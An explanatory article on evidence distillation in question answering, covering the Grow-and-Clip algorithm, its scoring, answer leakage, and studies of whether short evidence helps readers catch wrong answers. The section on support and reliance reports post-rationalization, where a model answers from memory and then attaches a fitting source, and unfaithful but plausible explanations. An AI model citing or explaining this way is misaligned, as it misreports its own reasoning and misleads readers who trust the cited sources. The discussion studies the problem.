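# Evidence distillation in question answering: how short evidence for an answer is selected, and whether it shows what the model used

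## What it means for evidence to explain an answer

Evidence distillation is the natural language processing task of cutting a text down to the few words that support a given answer to a question. The answer normally comes from a question-answering system, a program that takes a question in everyday language and returns a short reply. Most such systems also read a text, called the context, such as an encyclopedia paragraph, a contract or a few web pages. Evidence is the part of the context, or a rewording of part of it, that the system shows as the reason for its answer. It helps people check the answer, just as a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the relevant line of the patient's notes.

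### Marking an answer and writing one

Some question-answering systems can only mark an answer in a passage. Many of these systems trained on *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the accompanying paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions that precipitation "falls under gravity", and a system asked what causes precipitation to fall should mark the word "gravity".

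*BERT* (2018), the paper behind a widely used language model of that name, describes how the marking works. The model reads the question and the passage as one sequence of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write) and turns each token i into a list of numbers, Tᵢ. Training adds one more list of numbers, S, for the start of an answer. The probability that the answer starts at token i is then

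Pᵢ = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the passage. A second list, E, does the same for the end. The system returns the stretch whose start and end score best together. It can never return a word that is not on the page.

Today's chatbots write their answers instead. A language model produces one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, write this as p(R | C, Q), where R is the answer, C is the context and Q is the question. If the answer's tokens are r₁, r₂ and so on, this equals p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) and so on to the last token. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72. Much of the research on evidence consists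 of changing C and measuring how the answer's probability changes.

The context often comes from a search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In this design, one component fetches documents that match the question, and a language model answers with those documents in its context. Their system searched Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. It could get a fact from this searchable index or from the model's own parameters, the numbers set by training. What a model can state from its parameters without any context is its parametric knowledge. The system sometimes gave the right answer when none of the fetched documents contained it. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since a system that can only mark spans must fail on such questions.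 But it also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

Comparing a system's answer with the one a person gave calls for a score, and Rajpurkar and colleagues use two. Exact match asks whether the answers are identical. F1 gives partial credit for words in common. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without its article the reference has four words. Both of the system's words occur there, so precision, the share of the system's words that are right, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the system found, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

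F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Exact match is 0, which seems harsh. Human annotators also differed between these two phrases, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report that most mismatches between people were harmless in this way. If a question has several reference answers, each score uses the closest one. Neither score uses the context, so a lucky guess scores as high as the same answer reached by careful reading.

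### The distillation task

*Grow-and-Clip* (Chen, Xiao and Liu, 2022) proposed evidence distillation as a separate task. Given a question, a context and an answer that a model predicted, the task is to produce a short piece of evidence that "helps to explain why" this is the answer to the question.

Earlier systems had mostly shown the reader either the source document or a few whole sentences from it. Chen and colleagues thought both were too coarse. A document is usually too long for readers to find the relevant part. Sentences are better, but they can still include irrelevant words. In the paper's opening example, an earlier method had selected two sentences with 37 words, of which only 16 bore on the question. The useful words were in different clauses, so selecting whole sentences could not separate them from the other 21. Chen and colleagues argue that such surplus words distract readers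 and make the explanation harder to follow. Their algorithm therefore selects words rather than whole sentences, by growing and then clipping a tree of words. One example is weak evidence, though, and many readers would prefer 37 fluent words to 16 disjointed ones. Chen and colleagues partly accept this second point, since they require evidence to be readable as well as short.

Chen and colleagues' definition of the task includes the question, the answer and the context, but not the model that gave the answer. They distill evidence in the same way when a human annotator supplied the answer, in which case there is no prediction to explain. Their algorithm does use a question-answering model to choose and score text, but this need not be the model that gave the answer. Yet they also write that the evidence "explains how this answer was predicted". In their example, a system names Berlin as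 Albert Einstein's birthplace and shows, as evidence, a sentence about Einstein moving to Berlin. A reader will rightly distrust that answer, but still cannot tell whether the system confused moving to a city with being born there, or whether it got "Berlin" from somewhere else and the algorithm then picked the nearest sentence containing the word.

### Support and reliance

Evidence for an answer can mean text that supports the answer or text that led the model to it. A text supports an answer if the answer can be inferred from it, and a reader can check this using only the text and the answer. Whether the text led the model to the answer depends on what caused that particular model to give it on that particular occasion. Evidence is called faithful if it shows what the model relied on.

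Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish the possible sources of an answer with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin". It could have done so from its parametric knowledge alone, but it also has retrieved documents to draw on and cite.

| What the model cites for "Berlin" | Does it support the answer? | Did the model rely on it? |
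|---|---|---|
| A document stating that Berlin is the capital, from which the model took the answer | Yes | Yes |
| The same document, which the model attached to an answer from memory | Yes | No |
| A document stating that Bonn is no longer the capital, which the model used in answering | No | Yes |
| A document about Berlin's nightlife, which the model attached because the word "Berlin" occurs in it | No | No |

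A reader can't tell the first two rows apart by rereading the document, because the answer and the citation are the same in both. Wallat and colleagues call the behaviour in the second row post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from memory and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

A model can rely on a text that does not support its answer, usually because it misreads the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for supporting text may then find nothing, while a search for the cause would find the misread passage. If the system in the Einstein example did misread the sentence about moving to Berlin, that sentence is a good explanation of the answer even though it is bad support for it.

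A citation can support an answer and show where it came from even when the answer is false, as when a model copies a false statement from an unreliable document. Wallat and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a retrieved document wrongly names Bonn as the capital and the model still correctly answers "Berlin", but with a wrong citation.

A single phrase can come partly from a retrieved document and partly from the model's parameters. The table makes a useful simplification by treating reliance as yes or no. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) does the same by classifying the origin of each cited claim as either contextual or parametric. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a document started the title and the parameters completed it. One retrieved document that mentioned the novel weighed heavily when the system produced the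 word "Sun", and after that no document mattered much more than another. Given only the words "The Sun", a version of the generator without any documents also completed the title.

### Why support might not be enough

One could argue that only engineers need to know whether the model relied on the cited passage. If the passage supports the answer, readers can check the answer against it, and what happened inside the model hardly matters. This seems mostly right for readers who do check and are competent to judge the passage.

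Checking an answer against its source is not enough for many readers. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex enough that this check can be inadequate, and where people end up trusting the system because it appears to have consulted good sources. That trust is justified only if the system did consult them. Abbas and colleagues add that a model that picks its citation after settling on an answer will pick one that agrees, so the agreement confirms very little. They conclude that support is necessary but not sufficient for a good citation. Knowing what the model used also matters when an answer is wrong, because someone has to decide whether to correct the document or the model.

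*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) notes that most evaluations of citations nevertheless check whether the passage supports the sentence, and that it is harder to tell whether the model used the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that cited documents had a causal influence as a "critical, unverified assumption".

### Two older pairs of terms

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name the two sides of the same split in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, whether they contain it word for word, paraphrase it or imply it. The same sources would corroborate the statement whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution finds sources that affected a given model's output, judged by what the model would have produced without each source.

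Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution for training data, where testing an answer "without" a source means retraining the model with that source left out. In an appendix they extend the idea to text in the context, where the test only requires deleting the source and asking again. One of their proposed tests compares the meanings of the two answers. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. The source contributed if removing it changes the reply to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the reply becomes "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction between contributive and corroborative attribution to the context and studied the contributive kind. In these terms, the task of Chen and colleagues is corroborative, despite what they say about prediction, because their procedure would return the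 same evidence for the same answer from any model and so cannot distinguish one model's reasons from another's.

The other pair is plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is close to support but not the same. A careless reader may find the nightlife document convincing because it mentions the right city, and a passage of dense legal prose may imply an answer without convincing anyone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

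Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, because it contains no sign of the mismatch. People cannot catch the problem by inspection, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out scoring faithfulness against evidence that human annotators selected, since that evidence reflects what people think the model should have used.

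They also distrust usefulness as a test. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

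Researchers use the word "faithfulness" in different senses. Some say "answer faithfulness" when they mean that the cited document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it both supports the claim and helped to cause it, which excludes the document about Bonn. Jacovi and Goldberg do not require the evidence to support the answer, since wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones do. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will misdescribe it on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

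According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Results for the same kind of explanation can also vary with the task and the model.

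## How short evidence is scored: support, length and readability

Chen and colleagues score each way of cutting a passage for support, length and readability, and add the three scores together. Their algorithm compares the totals to decide which words to cut.

### Three scores and their sum

The informativeness score measures support. Chen and colleagues train a question-answering model to extract answers from full contexts, then give it the question with only the candidate evidence. The score is the F1, or word overlap, between the answer this model extracts and the answer that the evidence should explain, which does not have to be true. If a system wrongly names Berlin as Einstein's birthplace, a sentence gets the maximum score if the scoring model also extracts "Berlin" from it.

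Conciseness is one divided by the number of words:

C(e) = 1 / L(e)

where e is the evidence and L(e) is its length. If the evidence is no longer than the answer, C(e) is minus infinity, which rules it out. Without this rule the bare answer would often win. The answer plus one more word still passes.

Readability is one divided by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words of the evidence the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_L, each based on the words before it, then

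PPL(e) = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_L)^(1/L)

Suppose a two-word text gets the probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. Its perplexity is (2 × 50)^(1/2) = 10, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as if each word were picked from ten equally likely ones. The readability score is then 0.1. Perplexity is usually high for garbled text, because its words do not follow from one another, but it is also usually high for a fluent sentence full of rare names.

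The total, which Chen and colleagues call the hybrid score, is

H(e) = α × informativeness + β × readability + γ × conciseness

The three weights are positive and add up to 1. Chen and colleagues write that they determined the weights by experiment, but they do not report the values. No evidence can reach H = 1, the score they say marks the best evidence, because evidence has to be longer than the answer. It therefore has at least two words, and its conciseness is at most 0.5.

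### The duke in the battle of Hastings

Chen and colleagues illustrate the scores by comparing four candidate pieces of evidence for the question "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" The answer is "William the Conqueror", and the context is a 44-word sentence about the Normans.

| Candidate evidence | Words | Conciseness | Verdict of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "behalf duke, William the Conqueror Battle of Hastings" | 8 | 0.125 | Informative, but hard to read |
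| "William the Conqueror, led" | 4 | 0.25 | Concise, but not informative |
| "and an expedition on behalf of their duke … in 1066" | 25 | 0.04 | Readable, but not concise |
| "on behalf of their duke … at the Battle of Hastings" | 20 | 0.05 | Good on all three counts |

The 20-word candidate is the 25-word one without its first three words and last two. The cut raises its conciseness score by 0.01 and, with three equal weights, its total score by about 0.003. A perplexity of 19 for the longer text and 25 for the shorter would be enough to reverse their ranking. The longer text may well be more readable, because the cut removed "an expedition", the subject of "led", so the shorter text reads as if William himself "led to the Norman conquest".

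This happens because 1/L falls more slowly as L grows. Going from 4 words to 8 lowers 1/L by 0.125, while going from 25 words to 100 lowers it by only 0.03. γ would have to be much larger for length to make a real difference between the two long candidates. But a larger γ would help the four-word candidate most, because it leads the 20-word one by 0.20, twenty times the gap between the two long candidates. Scoring the share of the context that each candidate leaves out would have worked better here, since the two long candidates would then differ by 5 words in 44, or 0.11.

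### Perplexity from a model that fills in blanks

It is unclear what the readability score measured in practice. The formula requires a model that predicts each word from the words before it, but Chen and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) write in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that for such masked language models, "there is no direct way to estimate the log-likelihood of a sentence".

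A common substitute is the pseudo-perplexity of *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). It is calculated by hiding each token in turn, recording the probability that the model gives it from all the other tokens, and combining these probabilities as in ordinary perplexity. Kauf and Ivanova showed that the underlying method gives inflated scores to words outside the model's vocabulary, which are split into several tokens. When only one piece is hidden, the rest of the word makes it easier to predict. They got better results by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. Evidence for factual questions contains many unusual names, so the flaw could matter here.

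Chen and colleagues write that the perplexity comes from the model they had trained for question answering, but such a model outputs probabilities for where an answer starts and ends, not for the next word. They do not mention a substitute. However they computed it, the readability score seems to have been useful. In a test with BERT on the second version of *SQuAD*, they dropped each score from the sum in turn and had people rate the resulting evidence. Without the readability score, rated readability fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Rated informativeness fell from 0.86 to 0.73 without the informativeness score, and rated conciseness fell from 0.83 to 0.72 without the conciseness score.

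### Answer leakage

Chen and colleagues reject "William the Conqueror, led" because nobody could infer from it who was the duke at Hastings. It might still get a high informativeness score. A model that can only mark a span has four words to choose from, three of which are the answer, so it will probably mark those three and get an F1 of 1. In that case, with equal weights, the four-word candidate scores higher overall than the 20-word one unless its readability score is more than 0.20 lower.

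This problem, in which evidence states or signals the answer without giving a reason for it, is called answer leakage. Evidence cut from a passage is especially prone to it because the answer is itself part of the passage and normally has to appear in the evidence. Explanations that a person or a model writes freely can leak too. *RORA* (2024) describes explanations that merely restate or paraphrase the answer. They score highly because they make the answer easier for a scoring model to predict, even though they don't explain it.

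One remedy is to score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. Hase and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, as described in *REV* (2022). A separate model predicts the answers with and without the explanations. The gain in accuracy is averaged within each group, and then across the two groups. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 0.40, while the other 20 raise it by 0.05. The plain average is 0.33, but the adjusted one is (0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.225. Leaking explanations still count for half of the result, so the measure only reduces the problem. *RORA* goes further. It finds the words that probably leak the answer, edits them to make extra training examples, and trains a scoring model that does not depend on those words.

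### The information bottleneck

The trade-off between support and length has a general form, the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, apply it to explanations. X is the full input, Y is the correct answer and Z is the explanation. The best explanation is the Z that maximises

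I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits of uncertainty. An explanation that identifies the correct option therefore provides 2 bits of information about the answer, and one that only rules out two options provides 1 bit.

The number β, which is unrelated to the readability weight above, sets how much the score drops for each bit of information an explanation keeps about the input. Suppose a long explanation has 2 bits about the answer and 40 about the input, and a short one has 1 and 10. The long one scores higher at β = 0.01 (1.6 to 0.9), but the short one scores higher at β = 0.05 (0.5 to 0). Somebody has to choose β, just as somebody has to choose the weights in the hybrid score. The formula also has no term for readability.

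Taken literally, the formula favours leakage. If the input determines the answer, then for any β between 0 and 1 the best possible Z is the answer itself, because it contains all the information about Y and nothing else. If Z should give reasons for the answer, that requirement has to be added separately.

### Shorter explanations of science questions

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak could not compute mutual information for large language models, so they used two stand-ins: the probability a model gives the correct answer after reading the explanation, and the reduction in the explanation's length. They took 2,590 four-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, in English and in a Persian translation. Seven inexpensive models each chose an option and explained the choice. The models had no passage to shorten, so their explanations came from what they had learned in training.

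Each model then rewrote its explanation under nine length limits, from 10% to 90% shorter. At the 20% cut, a 50-word explanation could have at most 40 words. The models had to write these shorter versions from scratch, which avoids the broken sentences that trimming produces.

A single small model, Qwen3 1.7B, was given the question, an explanation and the four options, and each explanation's score was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak call this score sufficiency, but that term usually refers to a faithfulness test, in which the model that answered the question must give the same answer from the evidence alone. "Support score" is a clearer name for what they measured.

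To prevent leakage, they masked every option letter and every word-for-word copy of an option's text, but not paraphrases. If the correct option is "evaporation", the phrase "the water turned into vapour" stays unmasked, and it is debatable whether this leaks the answer or gives a reason for it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of reasoning that one model passes to another, therefore searches for the exact answer only in mathematics problems, and uses a language model to look for leaks where the answer could be reworded. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and discards the measurements where it finds a leak.

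The table gives the results for the full explanations, in percent. Accuracy here is apparently the share of questions for which the scoring model ranked the correct option highest.

| Explanations from | English accuracy | Persian accuracy | English support score | Persian support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.17 | 47.85 | 80.71 | 72.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.34 | 82.60 | 86.18 | 79.18 |
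| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.77 | 82.06 | 85.74 | 78.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90.74 | 80.24 | 87.32 | 76.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.76 | 79.62 | 86.76 | 75.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.20 | 78.38 | 83.05 | 74.77 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.00 | 75.04 | 86.18 | 71.63 |
| Command R | 85.00 | 69.23 | 81.81 | 66.12 |

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak write that explanations from all the models raised both accuracy and the support score, but the Persian support score was lower with explanations from two of the models than with none. The scoring model reached 72.82 with no explanation, 66.12 with explanations from Command R and 71.63 with explanations from Mistral Small.

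The baseline looks doubtful, though. When the scoring model ranks a wrong option first, the correct one can have a probability of at most 0.5. With 47.85% of answers right, the average probability of the correct option therefore cannot exceed 47.85 + 52.15 × 0.5 = 73.9%. To reach 72.82%, the model would have to give the correct option a probability close to 1 whenever it was right and close to 0.5 whenever it was wrong, which is hard to believe. Both baselines also have a support score above their accuracy, while every row with explanations has one below. Perhaps the researchers computed the baselines differently. If so, the shortfall in Persian may not be real, and the English gains in the support score are uncertain too. The gains in accuracy are large in both languages and probably more reliable.

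Accuracy and support scores fell as the explanations got shorter, and they fell faster in Persian. The effect of a 90% cut depended on the model. In English, accuracy with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini stayed above 84%, so DeepSeek's explanations kept about two thirds of their advantage over no explanation. Accuracy with explanations from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small dropped below 75%, close to the baseline. In Persian, explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku held up best after the 90% cut, with support scores above 66%, but 66% is below the Persian baseline, which is doubtful.

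Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also compared the meaning of short and full explanations, using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Some short explanations stayed very close to the original on this measure, but their support scores dropped noticeably. Evidently, a summary can keep the topic but lose the step that made the answer follow.

None of this tests faithfulness, because the model that scores the explanation is not the one that wrote it, and the score concerns the correct answer rather than the one the writing model chose. If a model picks a wrong option and its explanation accurately reports the misconception behind that choice, the explanation gets a low score.

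### Whether short evidence helps people catch wrong answers

High evidence scores are little indication that the answer is right. Nine graduate students rated Chen and colleagues' evidence, and the ratings did not differ significantly between evidence for predicted answers and evidence for true ones. The comparison is weak on *SQuAD*, where most of the predictions were correct, but the result raises the question of whether readers can use short evidence to catch a mistake.

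In an early study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) showed or read out a system's answers to 525 crowdworkers, 75 in each of seven groups. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, earning 15 cents for accepting a right answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. People who heard only the answer judged 57.2% correctly, compared with 68.1% for those who heard how confident the system was and 75.6% for those who heard the sentence containing the answer. Hearing a whole paragraph helped less than hearing the sentence, at 70.4%. On screen, accuracy was slightly higher with the paragraph (77.6%) than with the sentence (74.7%), but the difference was not significant.

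Even on screen, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers with a paragraph and 32% with a sentence. Most of the errors, 60 to 65%, involved evidence that was plausible but irrelevant to the question. The system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, and the evidence described him as a Portuguese priest without mentioning adoption. Another 30 to 35% came from overlapping words. Asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence that begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The rest of the sentence includes the American League in that total and gives 15 teams for each league. If an algorithm removed this correction by cutting the sentence after "National League", the evidence would score better on length and just as well on readability. It would also score well on support, because the scoring model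 would almost certainly extract "30" from it.

Newer studies compare passages with explanations that a language model writes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively), but correct judgements were faster with the shorter aids, taking 33 seconds with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation, compared with 46 with the full article.

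However, the kinds of errors differed. The averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. They rejected about 16% of the right answers with the paragraphs and 9% with the article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. The explanations were at a disadvantage because the model was prompted to justify the answer whether or not it was right, but evidence distillation also starts with an answer and looks for what supports it.

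Highlighting can have a similar effect. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models mark the facts in a question that each reasoning step used. Sixty-three students then had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy from 79% to 84% on correct answers but lowered it from 72% to 55% on incorrect ones.

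In a study of 24 people, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, estimated that readers caught 54% of wrong conclusions after medium-length explanations, 25% after short ones and 31% after long ones. The estimates are very imprecise (the interval for short explanations runs from 13% to 42%), and they rest on seven wrong explanations for different questions. One or two hard questions could produce the same pattern, so the study does not establish an ideal length.

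Evidence can only help people who look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, participants could open the evidence on the same page with one click, and most of the 208 participants named it as the most useful information they had for judging an AI system's fact-checks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* summarises a related study in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Many readers will apparently check evidence if doing so is easy, which is a good argument for keeping it short.

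Omissions from the evidence may matter more than its length. In *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people decided whether they would cite sentences from AI-written answers. The sources both supported and contradicted some of these sentences. With no highlights, people declined to cite 27.9% of the contradicted sentences. With the supporting passages highlighted in green, they declined 23.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the display also showed the contradicting passages in red, they declined 51.9%. Human annotators had chosen all the highlights, so model errors cannot explain the result. Like the green highlights, distilled evidence shows support for an answer, and none of the three scores falls when it omits a sentence that contradicts the answer.

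## Cutting a passage down to words: the grow-and-clip algorithm

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues presented in 2022 takes a question, an answer and a passage, and returns only some of the passage's words, in their original order. Its first module picks sentences and its second looks for words related to the question. The third and fourth arrange the material as a tree, and the fifth grows and clips that tree.

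### Choosing sentences and clue words

The first module feeds the passage's sentences to a question-answering model and stops as soon as the model gives the answer that needs evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the sentences read up to that point as the smallest set that contains enough information. It may not be the smallest, because a model that reads from the top would keep four useless sentences if only the fifth was needed. A diagram in the paper shows a more selective version that keeps only the second and last sentences. If the model never gives the exact answer, the module keeps the sentences that produced the closest one, measured by word overlap. It therefore always returns something, even if nothing in the passage supports the answer.

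When the answer is wrong, this search can hide the mistake. Suppose a passage has one sentence about Einstein's birth in Ulm and another about his move to Berlin, and a system has named Berlin as his birthplace. If the module tries the sentences separately, the model outputs "Ulm" from the first. This doesn't match "Berlin", so the module moves on to the second sentence and stops there. The later modules never receive the first sentence, which would have shown that the answer was wrong.

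The second module looks for clue words in the chosen sentences. It first drops question words, auxiliary verbs, function words and punctuation from the question. It then searches the sentences for each remaining word and its relatives in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Relatives include synonyms, words that share a broader term (as "oak" and "elm" share "tree"), and antonyms, so "lost" can be a clue word if the question is about who won.

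The paper's worked example is the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The NFL is the main American football league, and the champions of its two conferences, the AFC and the NFC, meet in the Super Bowl. The answer is "Denver Broncos". The chosen sentence begins "The American Football Conference (AFC) champion Denver Broncos defeated" and goes on to include the losing team (the NFC champion Carolina Panthers), the score (24–10) and the fact that this was Denver's third title. The clue words are "Football", "AFC", "Broncos", "NFC", "Super" and "Bowl". "NFC" is presumably there because it is related to "AFC", although the question is not about that conference.

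### Building the tree

The third module turns the sentence into a parse tree, a diagram of its grammar in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. Here the verb "defeated" is at the top. Each link gets an attention weight, a number that measures how much a language model draws on one word when it processes another.

Inside the model, each word i has a list of numbers qᵢ and each word j has a list kⱼ. The usual formula for the weight is

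aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The weights for one word add up to 1. If its scaled products with three words are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Chen and colleagues take the weights from the first layer of RoBERTa-large, where d is 64 and each of 16 parallel "heads" computes its own set. It is unclear how they get a single number for each link, because their formulas multiply the weights by a third list and combine the results of all the heads, which produces a list of numbers for each word rather than one weight for each pair of words. They may have averaged the 16 weights.

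The fourth module collects the clue words and the answer words from the tree, along with their parents (the words directly above them). Connected pieces form one small tree, and the others stay separate. Chen and colleagues call the result the evidence forest. The algorithm never deletes any part of it, so the evidence always contains the answer.

### Growing and clipping the Super Bowl sentence

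The fifth module joins the trees of the forest into one. The example has three trees, whose top words are "Conference" (4), "Conference" (15) and "title" (31). (Chen and colleagues number every token of the sentence, including brackets and the dash.) The links from these top words to their parents have weights of 0.2767, 0.2037 and 0.3230. The link from "title" has the highest weight, so the tree under "title" grows first, adding the parent "earn" (26) and the other branches under "earn". The module then compares the weights again, with "earn" in place of "title", and repeats this until all the trees have joined under "defeated" (11).

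Clipping removes branches that were not in the forest. For each such branch, the module computes the hybrid score (for support, readability and length) of the text without it.

| Top word of the branch | Score after removing the branch |
|---|---|
| Token 32, probably the full stop | 0.6439 |
| "Carolina" (20) | 0.6572 |
| "24" (22), with the dash and "10" | 0.7006 |
| "to" (25) | 0.6145 |

The algorithm removes the match score because doing so gives the highest total. The final evidence is "Football Conference (AFC) champion Denver Broncos defeated Football Conference (NFC) champion Carolina Panthers", followed by "to earn Super Bowl title".

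Length had almost no influence on this choice, even though clipping is supposed to make the evidence concise. The final evidence has 18 words. If the module had removed "to" instead of the three tokens of the match score "24–10", the evidence would have had 20 words, and 1/18 − 1/20 is less than 0.006. The two totals differ by 0.086, so nearly all of the difference must come from the other two scores, most likely readability, since the sentence needs "to" but reads well without "24–10".

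The unreported weights in the hybrid score cannot have been equal. With equal weights, an 18-word text with perfect scores for support and readability would reach (1 + 1 + 1/18) / 3 = 0.685, which is lower than the reported 0.7006.

Seven of the original sentence's 25 words are gone, and the clip removed only one of them. The other six are "American", "National", "their", "third" and two articles. They probably never entered the tree, because growing adds a word's parent and siblings but not its children. Both conferences are now called "Football Conference", so only the abbreviations distinguish them. The half about Carolina remains because "NFC" is a clue word. The evidence doesn't include the number 50, so readers who don't know what year Denver beat Carolina can't confirm that this was the right Super Bowl. The scoring model would probably extract "Denver Broncos" anyway.

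The setting M, which Chen and colleagues chose by experiment, determines how many times the algorithm clips. In this example, M is 1. The algorithm always makes the clip that leaves the highest score, even if that score is lower than before. If M is too large, it will keep removing branches even when every removal makes the evidence worse.

### Beyoncé and Solomon

Some sentences still read naturally after cutting. In another example, the answer is "singing and dancing" and the clue words are "Beyoncé", "performed" and "competitions". Growing the tree added "as a child" and a phrase about Houston, Texas, and clipping then removed the Houston phrase and the word "various". The result was "Beyoncé Giselle Knowles-Carter performed in singing and dancing competitions as a child".

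The algorithm went wrong on the question "In the Bible, who was the mother of Solomon?" The predicted answer, "bathsheba", was correct, but the evidence was "Solomon had brothers through Bathsheba, Nathan, Shammua, and Shobab", followed by "brothers through as many mothers". The phrase "as many mothers" only makes sense with a number before it, which the algorithm had evidently cut. After the cuts, a reader could also mistake Nathan for one of the mothers.

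Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge about how the child, David and the wife are related. They would have preferred "Solomon was the child to David and his wife Bathsheba", and they plan to add world knowledge. But knowledge alone would not produce this sentence, because the algorithm can only delete words, so the passage would have to contain these words in this order.

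### Ratings and ablations

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on *SQuAD* and on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions whose contexts are web pages or Wikipedia articles. Nine question-answering models supplied the answers for each collection, including BERT, T5 and DeBERTa on *SQuAD*, and Longformer and a retrieval-augmented generation system on TriviaQA. On average, the algorithm removed 78.5% of the words on *SQuAD* and 87.2% on TriviaQA.

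Much of this reduction probably came from choosing sentences. The algorithm removed 7 of the 25 words (28%) in the Super Bowl sentence. If this is typical of *SQuAD*, sentence selection must have removed about 70% of the passage, because removing 28% of the remaining 30% brings the total to about 78%.

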